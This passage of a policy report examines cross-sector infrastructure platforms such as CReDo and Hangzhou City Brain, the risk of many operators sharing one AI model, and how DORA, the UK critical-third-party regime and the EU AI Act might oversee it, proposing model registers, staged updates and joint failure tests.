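The United Kingdom's Climate Resilience Demonstrator (CReDo) models how floods would affect electricity, water and telecoms in part of East Anglia. UK Power Networks, Anglian Water and BT supplied data on their sites, including existing flood defences and the cost of repairs. CReDo first works out which sites a flood would disable, then follows the dependencies to find which others would fail. It can't operate anything, but its 2023 version produced a short list of recommended investments, according to *CReDo Phase 2* (2023) by Frontier Economics, the consultancy that developed its economic method. That put it on step 3, although the advice concerned flood defences and not the daily running of a network.

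CReDo's successor, CReDo+, covers heat as well as floods. It still receives no live data, according to *CReDO+*, an October 2026 account by DAFNI, the research platform that hosts it. DAFNI describes adding costs as a possible later extension, so CReDo+ seems to be on step 2. An operator can see that another company's network caused a failure at one of its own sites, but not the details of that company's equipment.

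Virtual Singapore, which the government announced in 2014, is a three-dimensional model of the whole city-state. It combines maps, terrain and building data from several agencies. Planners can use it to estimate how much sunlight a roof would get for solar panels, or how a crowd would leave a stadium, but it doesn't control any infrastructure.

| Platform | Main information | What it can operate | Who can overrule it | Step |
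|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rio operations centre | Cameras, weather, transport, emergencies | Little directly; agencies run their own equipment | Each agency | 2 |
| Hangzhou City Brain | Traffic, cameras, parking, hospital payments | Some traffic lights | Traffic police | Partly 4 |
| Prayagraj centre | Cameras, traffic, parking | Electronic road signs | Police and administrators | 1, partly 2 |
| CReDo (2023) | Electricity, water and telecoms sites | Nothing | The three companies | 3 |
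| Virtual Singapore | Maps, terrain, buildings | Nothing | Government planners | 2 |

None of the five is known to operate equipment in two sectors. They have made it easier to share information across sectors, but most barriers to sending commands across sectors remain.

### What the cities have gained

In Hangzhou's Xiaoshan district, emergency vehicles arrived seven minutes sooner and response times halved, according to Alibaba Cloud's *City Brain*. That implies a fall from about 14 minutes to seven, which could save lives. Joining traffic and emergency services makes this possible, because a platform that has an ambulance's route can turn the lights green ahead of it. *Optimizing Urban Mobility in Hangzhou* (Guo and Leong) also reports faster emergency responses and better traffic flow in pilot areas.

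The evidence on ordinary traffic is weaker than it looks. The city government, Alibaba and Beijing Review all report improvements of about 15 per cent, but in different things: how fast cars pass through intersections, average speed, and the "fluidity" of traffic. All three figures may come from one measurement by the city or its supplier. A comparison with similar districts that had ordinary traffic lights would be better evidence.

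Rio's centre held 90 planning meetings with more than 40 agencies for the G20 events. *Urban resilience in major events* credits this coordination with helping to keep the city safe and its services running. The study relied largely on the centre's own records and had no comparison case, so it can't show how the city would have managed without the centre. Still, seating a bus controller and a fire officer at the same desk is a simple way to help them share information.

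### What CReDo found

An electricity company knows which of its substations might flood, but it may not know that one of them supplies a sewage pumping station with no generator. The water company knows that the station has no generator, but it may not know that the substation might flood. Neither company could then foresee the whole failure from its own data. Frontier Economics' *Identifying the Expected Impacts of CReDo* (2022) calls this an information barrier.

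The 2023 version simulated a severe coastal flood with a 1 in 500 chance of happening in any year. The flood disabled 79 sites directly, and another 230 failed because other sites had failed, almost three for each flooded site. That ratio may not be typical, because Frontier Economics chose this flood partly for its useful mix of direct and cascading failures. The 230 also include failures within a single company, such as one substation cutting off another. Frontier Economics kept the failure paths confidential, so nobody outside the project can tell how many failures crossed between sectors.

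CReDo then ranked the flooded sites by how much losing each one would cost its owner, and again by how much it would cost all three networks together. UK Power Networks' own ranking put a large substation second and a smaller one third. The joint ranking reversed their order because the smaller substation supplied important water and telecoms sites.

Frontier Economics compared two ways of spending £1.1 million on flood protection. The companies would avoid £15.0 million of damage if each protected the sites that mattered most to itself, and £17.2 million if they followed the joint ranking. Without new protection, the damage would be £26.7 million or £27.6 million (the report gives both figures).

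The joint plan therefore avoided about 15 per cent more damage for the same money, but most of the benefit was available without sharing data. Nine of the ten highest-ranked sites belonged to UK Power Networks, and its own ranking had them in nearly the right order. The larger gain probably comes from moving money between companies. Anglian Water's most important flooded site ranked fourth overall, so some of its budget would have done more good at a substation it didn't own.

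These figures apply only if the flood happens. The chance of that is 1 in 500 a year, so avoiding £17.2 million of damage is worth an average of £34,400 a year, and the defences would take about 32 years to pay for themselves. They would pay for themselves sooner if they also stopped smaller, more frequent floods, which the comparison left out.

Estimates of the national benefit vary widely. In a 2022 simulation using invented data, Frontier Economics estimated it at £81 million to £186 million by 2050. The CReDo+ project summary, published by the Energy Networks Association, estimates £4.4 billion by 2080. The second estimate covers a longer period and more kinds of weather, but a gap of more than twentyfold suggests that neither is a reliable forecast.

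### What can go wrong on each step

A shared display can give everyone the same wrong picture, much as a shared record can mislead several agents. *Rio Operations Center launches application to speed up the response to incidents* (Rio City Hall, 2021) describes an app, launched that year, through which city teams report fallen trees, flooded roads and burning vehicles directly to the centre's system. Suppose a team marks the wrong road as flooded. The bus company, the ambulance service and the police might then all avoid the clear road and drive towards the water. But a bus controller whose driver is on the clear road can correct the error for everyone in the room as quickly as it spread.

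Shared predictions may also be wrong because the model is out of date. Suppose 5 per cent of the connections in a region change each year and nobody updates the region's digital twin for two years. Nearly 10 per cent of the model's connections would then be wrong, and a predicted cascade through three connections would have about a 1 in 4 chance of including a wrong one.

CReDo's models have also left out things that affect how far a failure spreads. The first version omitted backup generators and batteries. The 2023 version included some of them, but it assumed every outage lasts 48 hours and left out BT's mobile network. Records of failures in rare weather are sparse, according to UK Power Networks' *Climate Resilience Decision Optimiser (CREDO+)*, so the newer models rely partly on experts' judgement. If the experts underestimate how badly heat affects transformers, every user of the platform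 will too.

Advice shared across sectors can lead a company to go without its own backup. Suppose a water company plans to buy a generator for a pumping station, but a joint analysis shows that protecting the local substation would do more good for the same money. Protecting the substation instead is better in a flood, but if a fire disables the substation, the pumping station has no generator. CReDo's 2023 comparison could not measure this risk because it covered one flood and did not include new generators among the possible investments.

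Under shared command, a city's staff or software might use one account for traffic lights, street lights and flood pumps, so one mistake or stolen password could affect all three. Separate accounts would prevent this. The safe ranges and independent switches that protect a waterworks would limit the damage done through any one account.

A city can also lose the whole platform during an emergency, when power and telephone lines are most likely to fail. If Rio's centre went down, its agencies could return to their own control rooms, if they still had them. In the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh, seven cities' centres share one cloud platform, so its failure could affect all seven unless a backup took over.

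### The 2023 guidance and the failures on record

Seven agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada and New Zealand warn in CISA's *Cybersecurity Best Practices for Smart Cities* (2023) that putting previously separate infrastructure on one network gives attackers more ways in and could let disruption cascade across sectors. They add that administrators may lose sight of the combined risk, and that a single smart-city vendor may be riskier than vendors elsewhere because so many services depend on it. They also say that relying on AI may make it harder to see how connected devices operate.

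According to the guidance, joining services can also make them more efficient and resilient, and automation can make routine operations faster and more consistent. It recommends that cities give each user and device only the access it needs, and that they be able to run every critical service by hand and disconnect the systems from one another. It also recommends that staff keep paper copies of their emergency plans and practise them every year. These precautions would help with accidents as well as attacks, and would let a city keep a joint platform without depending on it.

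CISA gives a hypothetical example of a failure crossing between systems, in which an attacker gets into a city's sensor network and moves from there to its emergency alerts. A 2017 incident in Dallas shows what might happen next. On the night of 7 April, someone set off all 156 of the city's tornado sirens. Worried residents made more than 4,000 calls to the emergency number, and some callers waited several minutes for an answer. The failure spread from the sirens to the emergency telephone service through people's reactions, without any link between the two control systems.

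Baltimore's shared emergency system lost automated dispatch for about 17 hours in March 2018 after a ransomware attack. A technician fixing the dispatch software had changed a firewall and accidentally left an opening, which the attackers used. Staff took details by hand and passed them on, so callers could still get help. In the same month, ransomware disabled computers in several departments of Atlanta's city government. Police officers wrote reports by hand and courts postponed hearings. The emergency number and the water supply kept working, and the attack did not reach the equipment that delivers water.

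Prayagraj's centre failed in a different way. On 29 January 2025 a crowd crush at the festival killed at least 30 people, by the official count, despite the cameras and the software that estimated crowd density. Someone still has to notice a dangerous crowd on a display, decide what to do and get officers through it in time.

None of these incidents shows a joint platform carrying an error from one sector's control system to another's. This is only mildly reassuring, since few joint platforms can send commands to control systems.

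### Have language models moved any platform up the scale?

Cities began adding language models to their systems in 2025, mostly to handle text and pictures. A chatbot at the Kumbh Mela answered visitors' questions in 11 languages. Shenzhen's Futian district introduced 70 AI "digital employees", built on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for office work such as drafting documents and sending residents' requests to the right department. In Kaohsiung, Taiwan, AI models describe what street cameras show and alert the department responsible.

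Kaohsiung's system adds interpretation to a display, and Futian's gives simple advice about who should handle a request. Neither is known to let an agent control equipment in two sectors. CReDo's technical lead wrote in 2023 that AI would help it use richer and more changeable data, but DAFNI's October 2026 account mentions no language-model agent.

A centre could reach step 4 without anyone giving an agent a new login. Suppose an agent in a centre like Rio's reads the incident reports and suggests actions to each of 40 agencies. At first, staff check every suggestion. After a year of good advice, most staff approve suggestions without checking them. The agencies can still refuse, but in practice the agent is now directing buses, road crews and ambulances.

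A centre could watch for this by recording how often each agency rejects or changes a suggestion. A rate close to zero might mean the advice is excellent or that nobody reads it. To find out which, the centre could include a few deliberately wrong suggestions in its yearly drill and count how many staff approve.

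## Who could see and limit a risk that crosses sectors?

City operations centres like Rio's put several services in one room, but most countries still regulate those services separately, with one body for electricity, another for telecoms and another for banks. Each regulator can examine how the companies it oversees use an AI model and find nothing wrong, while nobody counts how many services depend on that model.

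Suppose companies that use the same AI model serve a tenth of the customers in each of four sectors: electricity, water, payments and mobile phones. Each regulator decides that its sector could cope if those companies all failed at once, because nine-tenths of customers would be unaffected. If the companies failed in all four sectors and their customers were spread at random, about 34 per cent of households would lose at least one service, and 5 per cent would lose two or more. If the companies all served the same region, the same tenth of households could lose all four. To find out which case applies, a regulator would need customer maps from all four sectors, but it normally has only its own.

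Contingency plans can have the same weakness. An electricity company may plan to phone its repair crews if its dispatch agent fails. The phone company may plan to run its masts on batteries until the electricity company restores power. A regulator could reasonably approve either plan. But if both companies' agents fail during a storm, the crews may lose phone service before they fix the lines.

### What financial regulators know

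Financial regulators have gone further than most in measuring how much their firms rely on shared suppliers. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports on a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Outside suppliers' AI was in 53 per cent of the systems that mattered most to firms, up from 35 per cent in 2024. Only 24 per cent of respondents reported deep knowledge of outside suppliers' AI, compared with 77 per cent for their own. To oversee suppliers, 81 per cent relied on assurances and contracts. Banks can't tell regulators which model is inside a product if they don't know themselves.

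The 53 per cent describes a fairly small group, since only about 7 per cent of all reported AI systems were in this most important category. It also doesn't show how many firms use the same supplier. The previous edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), came closer to showing this. The top three suppliers accounted for 44 per cent of the model providers that firms reported and 73 per cent of the cloud providers. Those figures cover only finance, so they can't show whether a bank's supplier also serves a power company.

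### Three regimes for shared suppliers

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms to keep registers of their contracts with technology suppliers. Supervisors collected these registers and assessed how important each supplier was, whether it supported critical functions and how easily firms could replace it, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). They then designated 19 companies as critical, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, and can now examine how these companies manage their risks.

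DORA's definition of a supplier is broad enough to include an AI developer, but none of the 19 designated suppliers is a specialist AI company. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, expects AI companies to meet the criteria for designation in future but gave no timetable, according to Reuters' *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say*. Designation may not give supervisors much power. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited.

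The first annual report under DORA attributes a third of technology failures to outside suppliers (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*). That is a good reason to supervise suppliers, but a supplier's failure may affect one bank or hundreds, so the figure doesn't measure common-mode risk.

In the United Kingdom, the Treasury designates certain suppliers as "critical third parties", and the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA oversee them jointly. The cloud companies Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle came under the regime on 13 July 2026. In November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). The regulators can demand information from these suppliers, assess their resilience and make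 rules for them.

None of the nine is a specialist AI developer, although Parliament's Treasury Committee had wanted the major AI and cloud providers designated by the end of 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. Google and Microsoft sell access to AI models through their clouds, but the Treasury did not say in its July announcement whether the regulators would oversee those models. Breeden (2026) wrote in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* that the Bank rejects the Committee's charge that it is taking a "wait and see" approach to AI.

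The UK regime covers only the systemic services a supplier provides to the financial sector, not its wider operations, according to HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* (2026). If a cloud company ran the same model for a bank and a water company, the regulators could ask about the bank's service but not the water company's. British and European regulators have also agreed to cooperate on critical suppliers, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026). Because both sides regulate finance, their agreement does not extend oversight to other sectors.

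The EU AI Act regulates AI developers directly, whichever sectors their customers are in. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, protect the model from attackers and report serious incidents. These incidents include serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

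These duties could cover a flaw that many operators share, because the Act's definition of systemic risk takes account of a model's reach. But the risk must also be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, so an ordinary mistake repeated at a thousand companies may not qualify. The EU's voluntary code of practice for developers names four risks that they must always assess: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The list does not include simultaneous failure among a model's users, though developers are also supposed to look for other risks.

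| Regime | Does it reach AI developers? | Does it reach beyond finance? |
|---|---|---|
| DORA (EU) | It could, but supervisors have designated no specialist AI company | No |
| Critical third parties (UK) | It could, but the Treasury has designated no specialist AI company | No |
| AI Act (EU) | Yes, with extra duties for the most capable models | Yes |

European financial supervisors have a map of suppliers and their customers, but only for finance. The AI Act's enforcers have authority over AI model developers but no comparable map. A developer may not know every operator that uses its model through a cloud service or inside another company's product. Another EU law, the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, requires governments to consider how sectors depend on one another. A government could use it to ask about shared models, but the directive doesn't specifically require that.

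This half of premise 5 is largely right. Existing institutions could limit some of the risk from shared models, but none of these three regimes provides a measure of how much of that risk crosses sectors.

### A register of models and staged updates

A register would list which models each operator uses and what those models can change. Regulators could use it to see when a town's electricity, water and phone companies all relied on one model, and to warn all three when that model went wrong, though the register wouldn't stop any failure by itself. DORA's registers show that collecting such data is practical, at least for contracts.

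The paperwork need not take much time. If 2,000 operators each listed ten systems and spent two hours on each, that would take 40,000 hours a year, or about 25 full-time jobs. Regulators could begin with the biggest users, since ten firms accounted for 43 per cent of all AI systems reported in the UK survey. Developers and cloud companies could also tell regulators who their customers are, which would help to find models that operators didn't know they had.

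Keeping the register accurate and secret would be harder. A register based on suppliers' assurances would repeat any mistakes in them. Attackers who obtained a complete register could see which model to target to disrupt the most services, so whoever kept it would have to protect it.

Staged updates would keep a bad update from reaching every operator at once. A vendor might update a quarter of its customers each week for four weeks, and stop if the first group had trouble. To protect people who depend on several services, it should also avoid updating a town's electricity and phone companies in the same week. The vendor would need to know where its customers operate, and a register could supply this.

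Staging an update works only if the fault appears quickly. Suppose a new version makes a serious mistake only in weather that occurs one day in 100. The first three groups would have up to 21 days to find the fault before the last group installed the update, and the chance of such weather in that time is about 19 per cent. So about four times in five, every operator would have the faulty version before anyone noticed.

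The main drawback is delay, which could leave operators exposed to attackers. According to Reuters, Denis Beau of the Bank of France suggested that regulators might eventually set deadlines for installing security patches because AI is speeding up the discovery of flaws. A three-day deadline, for example, would rule out a four-week rollout. Vendors could reduce the conflict by separating urgent security fixes from changes to how a model behaves, so that only the behaviour changes had to wait.

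### A second supplier and manual operation

A second supplier helps most when a model becomes unavailable. Form3, one of the five companies that the Treasury designated in November, runs its payment service on several clouds so that payments continue if one has trouble, according to The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs*. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And Cyber Resilience* describes a similar approach for AI, in which software layers coordinate different AI tools and reduce a firm's dependence on one model or vendor. That advice concerns cyber defence, but a haulier or water company could use the same design.

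An operator using two models would have to pay for two contracts, test its instructions and tools with both models, and repeat the tests after every update. It would also get less protection against bad judgement than against an outage, because different models often make similar mistakes.

A second supplier may also lack the capacity to serve everyone who needs it. If three suppliers each handle a third of the demand and one fails, the other two each have to handle 50 per cent more, assuming its customers divide evenly between them. If a supplier with 60 per cent of the market fails and its only rival has the other 40 per cent, the rival's load rises to two and a half times its usual level. An electricity company might test its fallback successfully on a quiet day, then find it overloaded when banks and phone companies switch to the same supplier at the same moment. Reserved capacity would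 help, but it costs money even when nobody uses it.

Practised manual operation protects against more kinds of failure, because trained staff who know there is a problem can take over whether the model is unavailable, badly updated or wrong. It would be cheap for some operators: the water company whose pumping agent saves £180 a day would lose £2,160 a year, plus some staff time, by running without it one day a month.

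Manual operation would be more expensive for a freight broker. If the broker receives 1,000 orders a day and a person can process 50, it needs 20 people to replace its agent. A broker that has kept only five people can process a quarter of the orders, so it should decide in advance which deliveries, such as medicines, to handle first. People can't react fast enough to run equipment that has to respond within a second, so that equipment needs simple automatic controls to fall back on.

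### Testing the loss of a shared model

A joint test could reveal where companies' plans rely on each other. Electricity, phone, freight and payment companies would take part on the same day, each using a simulation of its own services. In the first half, the organisers would withdraw the AI model the companies share. In the second half, they would leave it running but make it give plausible wrong answers, without telling staff which answers were wrong.

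The wrong answers are probably more useful to test than the outage, because people notice an outage at once. The organisers could compare how long staff took to notice a mistake with how long each service's reserves would last. If a phone company's staff needed six hours to notice that the model had misjudged a power cut, and the masts' batteries lasted four hours, the company would need longer-lasting batteries or better checks.

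If twenty organisations each sent ten people for two days, they would use 400 working days, at a cost of £200,000 if each day cost £500. Building realistic simulations would cost extra. Companies might be reluctant to show their weaknesses to regulators or competitors, so the organisers might have to publish only combined results.

Some existing exercises cover parts of this risk. In 2022 the Bank of England ran a cyber stress test in which payment data was corrupted, which resembles a model producing wrong output, but the test involved only finance. In NERC's GridEx, held every two years, electricity companies and others, such as gas and telecoms companies, practise responding to attacks on the grid. CISA's 2024 exercises on AI security incidents involved government agencies and technology companies, and one exercise was set in financial services. No published exercise seems to have simulated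 the loss or corruption of a model that several sectors share.

The UK's rules offer a starting point, because critical third parties must test how they would cope with severe disruption and practise their response with some of their financial customers. Financial regulators could invite a water or electricity company that used the same supplier to join these exercises, but they could not require it to take part because they have no authority over it.

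### Should AI become a critical infrastructure sector?

ARI, the American advocacy group, wants the US president to designate AI as the 17th critical infrastructure sector. A lead agency would set security standards with the industry, identify the most important companies and coordinate with other sectors. AI companies would have to report cyber incidents. ARI also wants Congress to fund research on securing AI data centres and to have CISA set up a task force to audit them.

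The government applies four tests to a proposed sector. The sector's members must provide common functions, disrupting them must be seriously harmful, existing regulation must be inadequate, and designation must bring real benefits. In 2024 the government declined to add space systems or the bioeconomy. Officials thought space was already too much a part of other sectors to be a separate one, and that the bioeconomy's risks were not distinctive enough.

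The objection to a space sector could apply equally to AI, which is useful mainly inside other industries. ARI replies that space already had regulators for its main functions, while no agency has comparable authority over AI. It adds that AI has unusual risks, such as poisoned training data and stolen models. The lack of a lead agency is the better argument, because an agency that dealt with every sector could at least ask which ones used the same model.

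But ARI argues mainly from attacks, such as an Iranian strike on Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026. Most of its proposals would protect AI companies from outsiders, and would do less to protect a water company from an error by its AI model. A law on reporting cyber incidents might not cover such an error, since nobody would have broken in. The lead agency could help with accidents too if the government also told it to keep a register and run joint tests.

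### Does the older case against oversight still apply?

Van Eeten and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 2011. They thought the case for more intrusive oversight was weak, since the cascades in their data followed a few known routes and mostly stopped quickly. Experts had called for a stronger government role, partly because they believed private operators spent too little on preventing cascades.

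That reasoning doesn't carry over well to common-mode failures. A hospital that knows it depends on the grid can buy a generator, and it benefits directly from doing so. It can't protect itself in the same way if the electricity company, the phone company and the ambulance service have all chosen the same AI model. It may not know they have, and each of them may have made a sensible choice. It also isn't very reassuring that cascades stop quickly, because a shared fault can start failures in many places without any of them spreading.

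The data also couldn't have shown this risk. Van Eeten and colleagues used news reports to study which failures caused others, and those reports came from before operators had general-purpose models to share. Two outages with the same hidden software fault could have looked like separate incidents.

Their caution about intrusive rules is still reasonable. The experts they disagreed with had also described a plausible danger with little evidence of how often it occurred, and there is even less evidence about shared AI models. Ordering every operator to buy a second model would be hard to justify, because the second model might make similar mistakes and so give little protection.

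A register and joint tests are much less intrusive, because operators would still choose their own models and run their own equipment. Regulators could start with systems that have write access or whose loss would stop a service. After a few years, the register would help regulators judge whether operators that share a model fail together more often than others. If they didn't, van Eeten and colleagues' conclusion would apply to shared models too, and regulators could drop the register.
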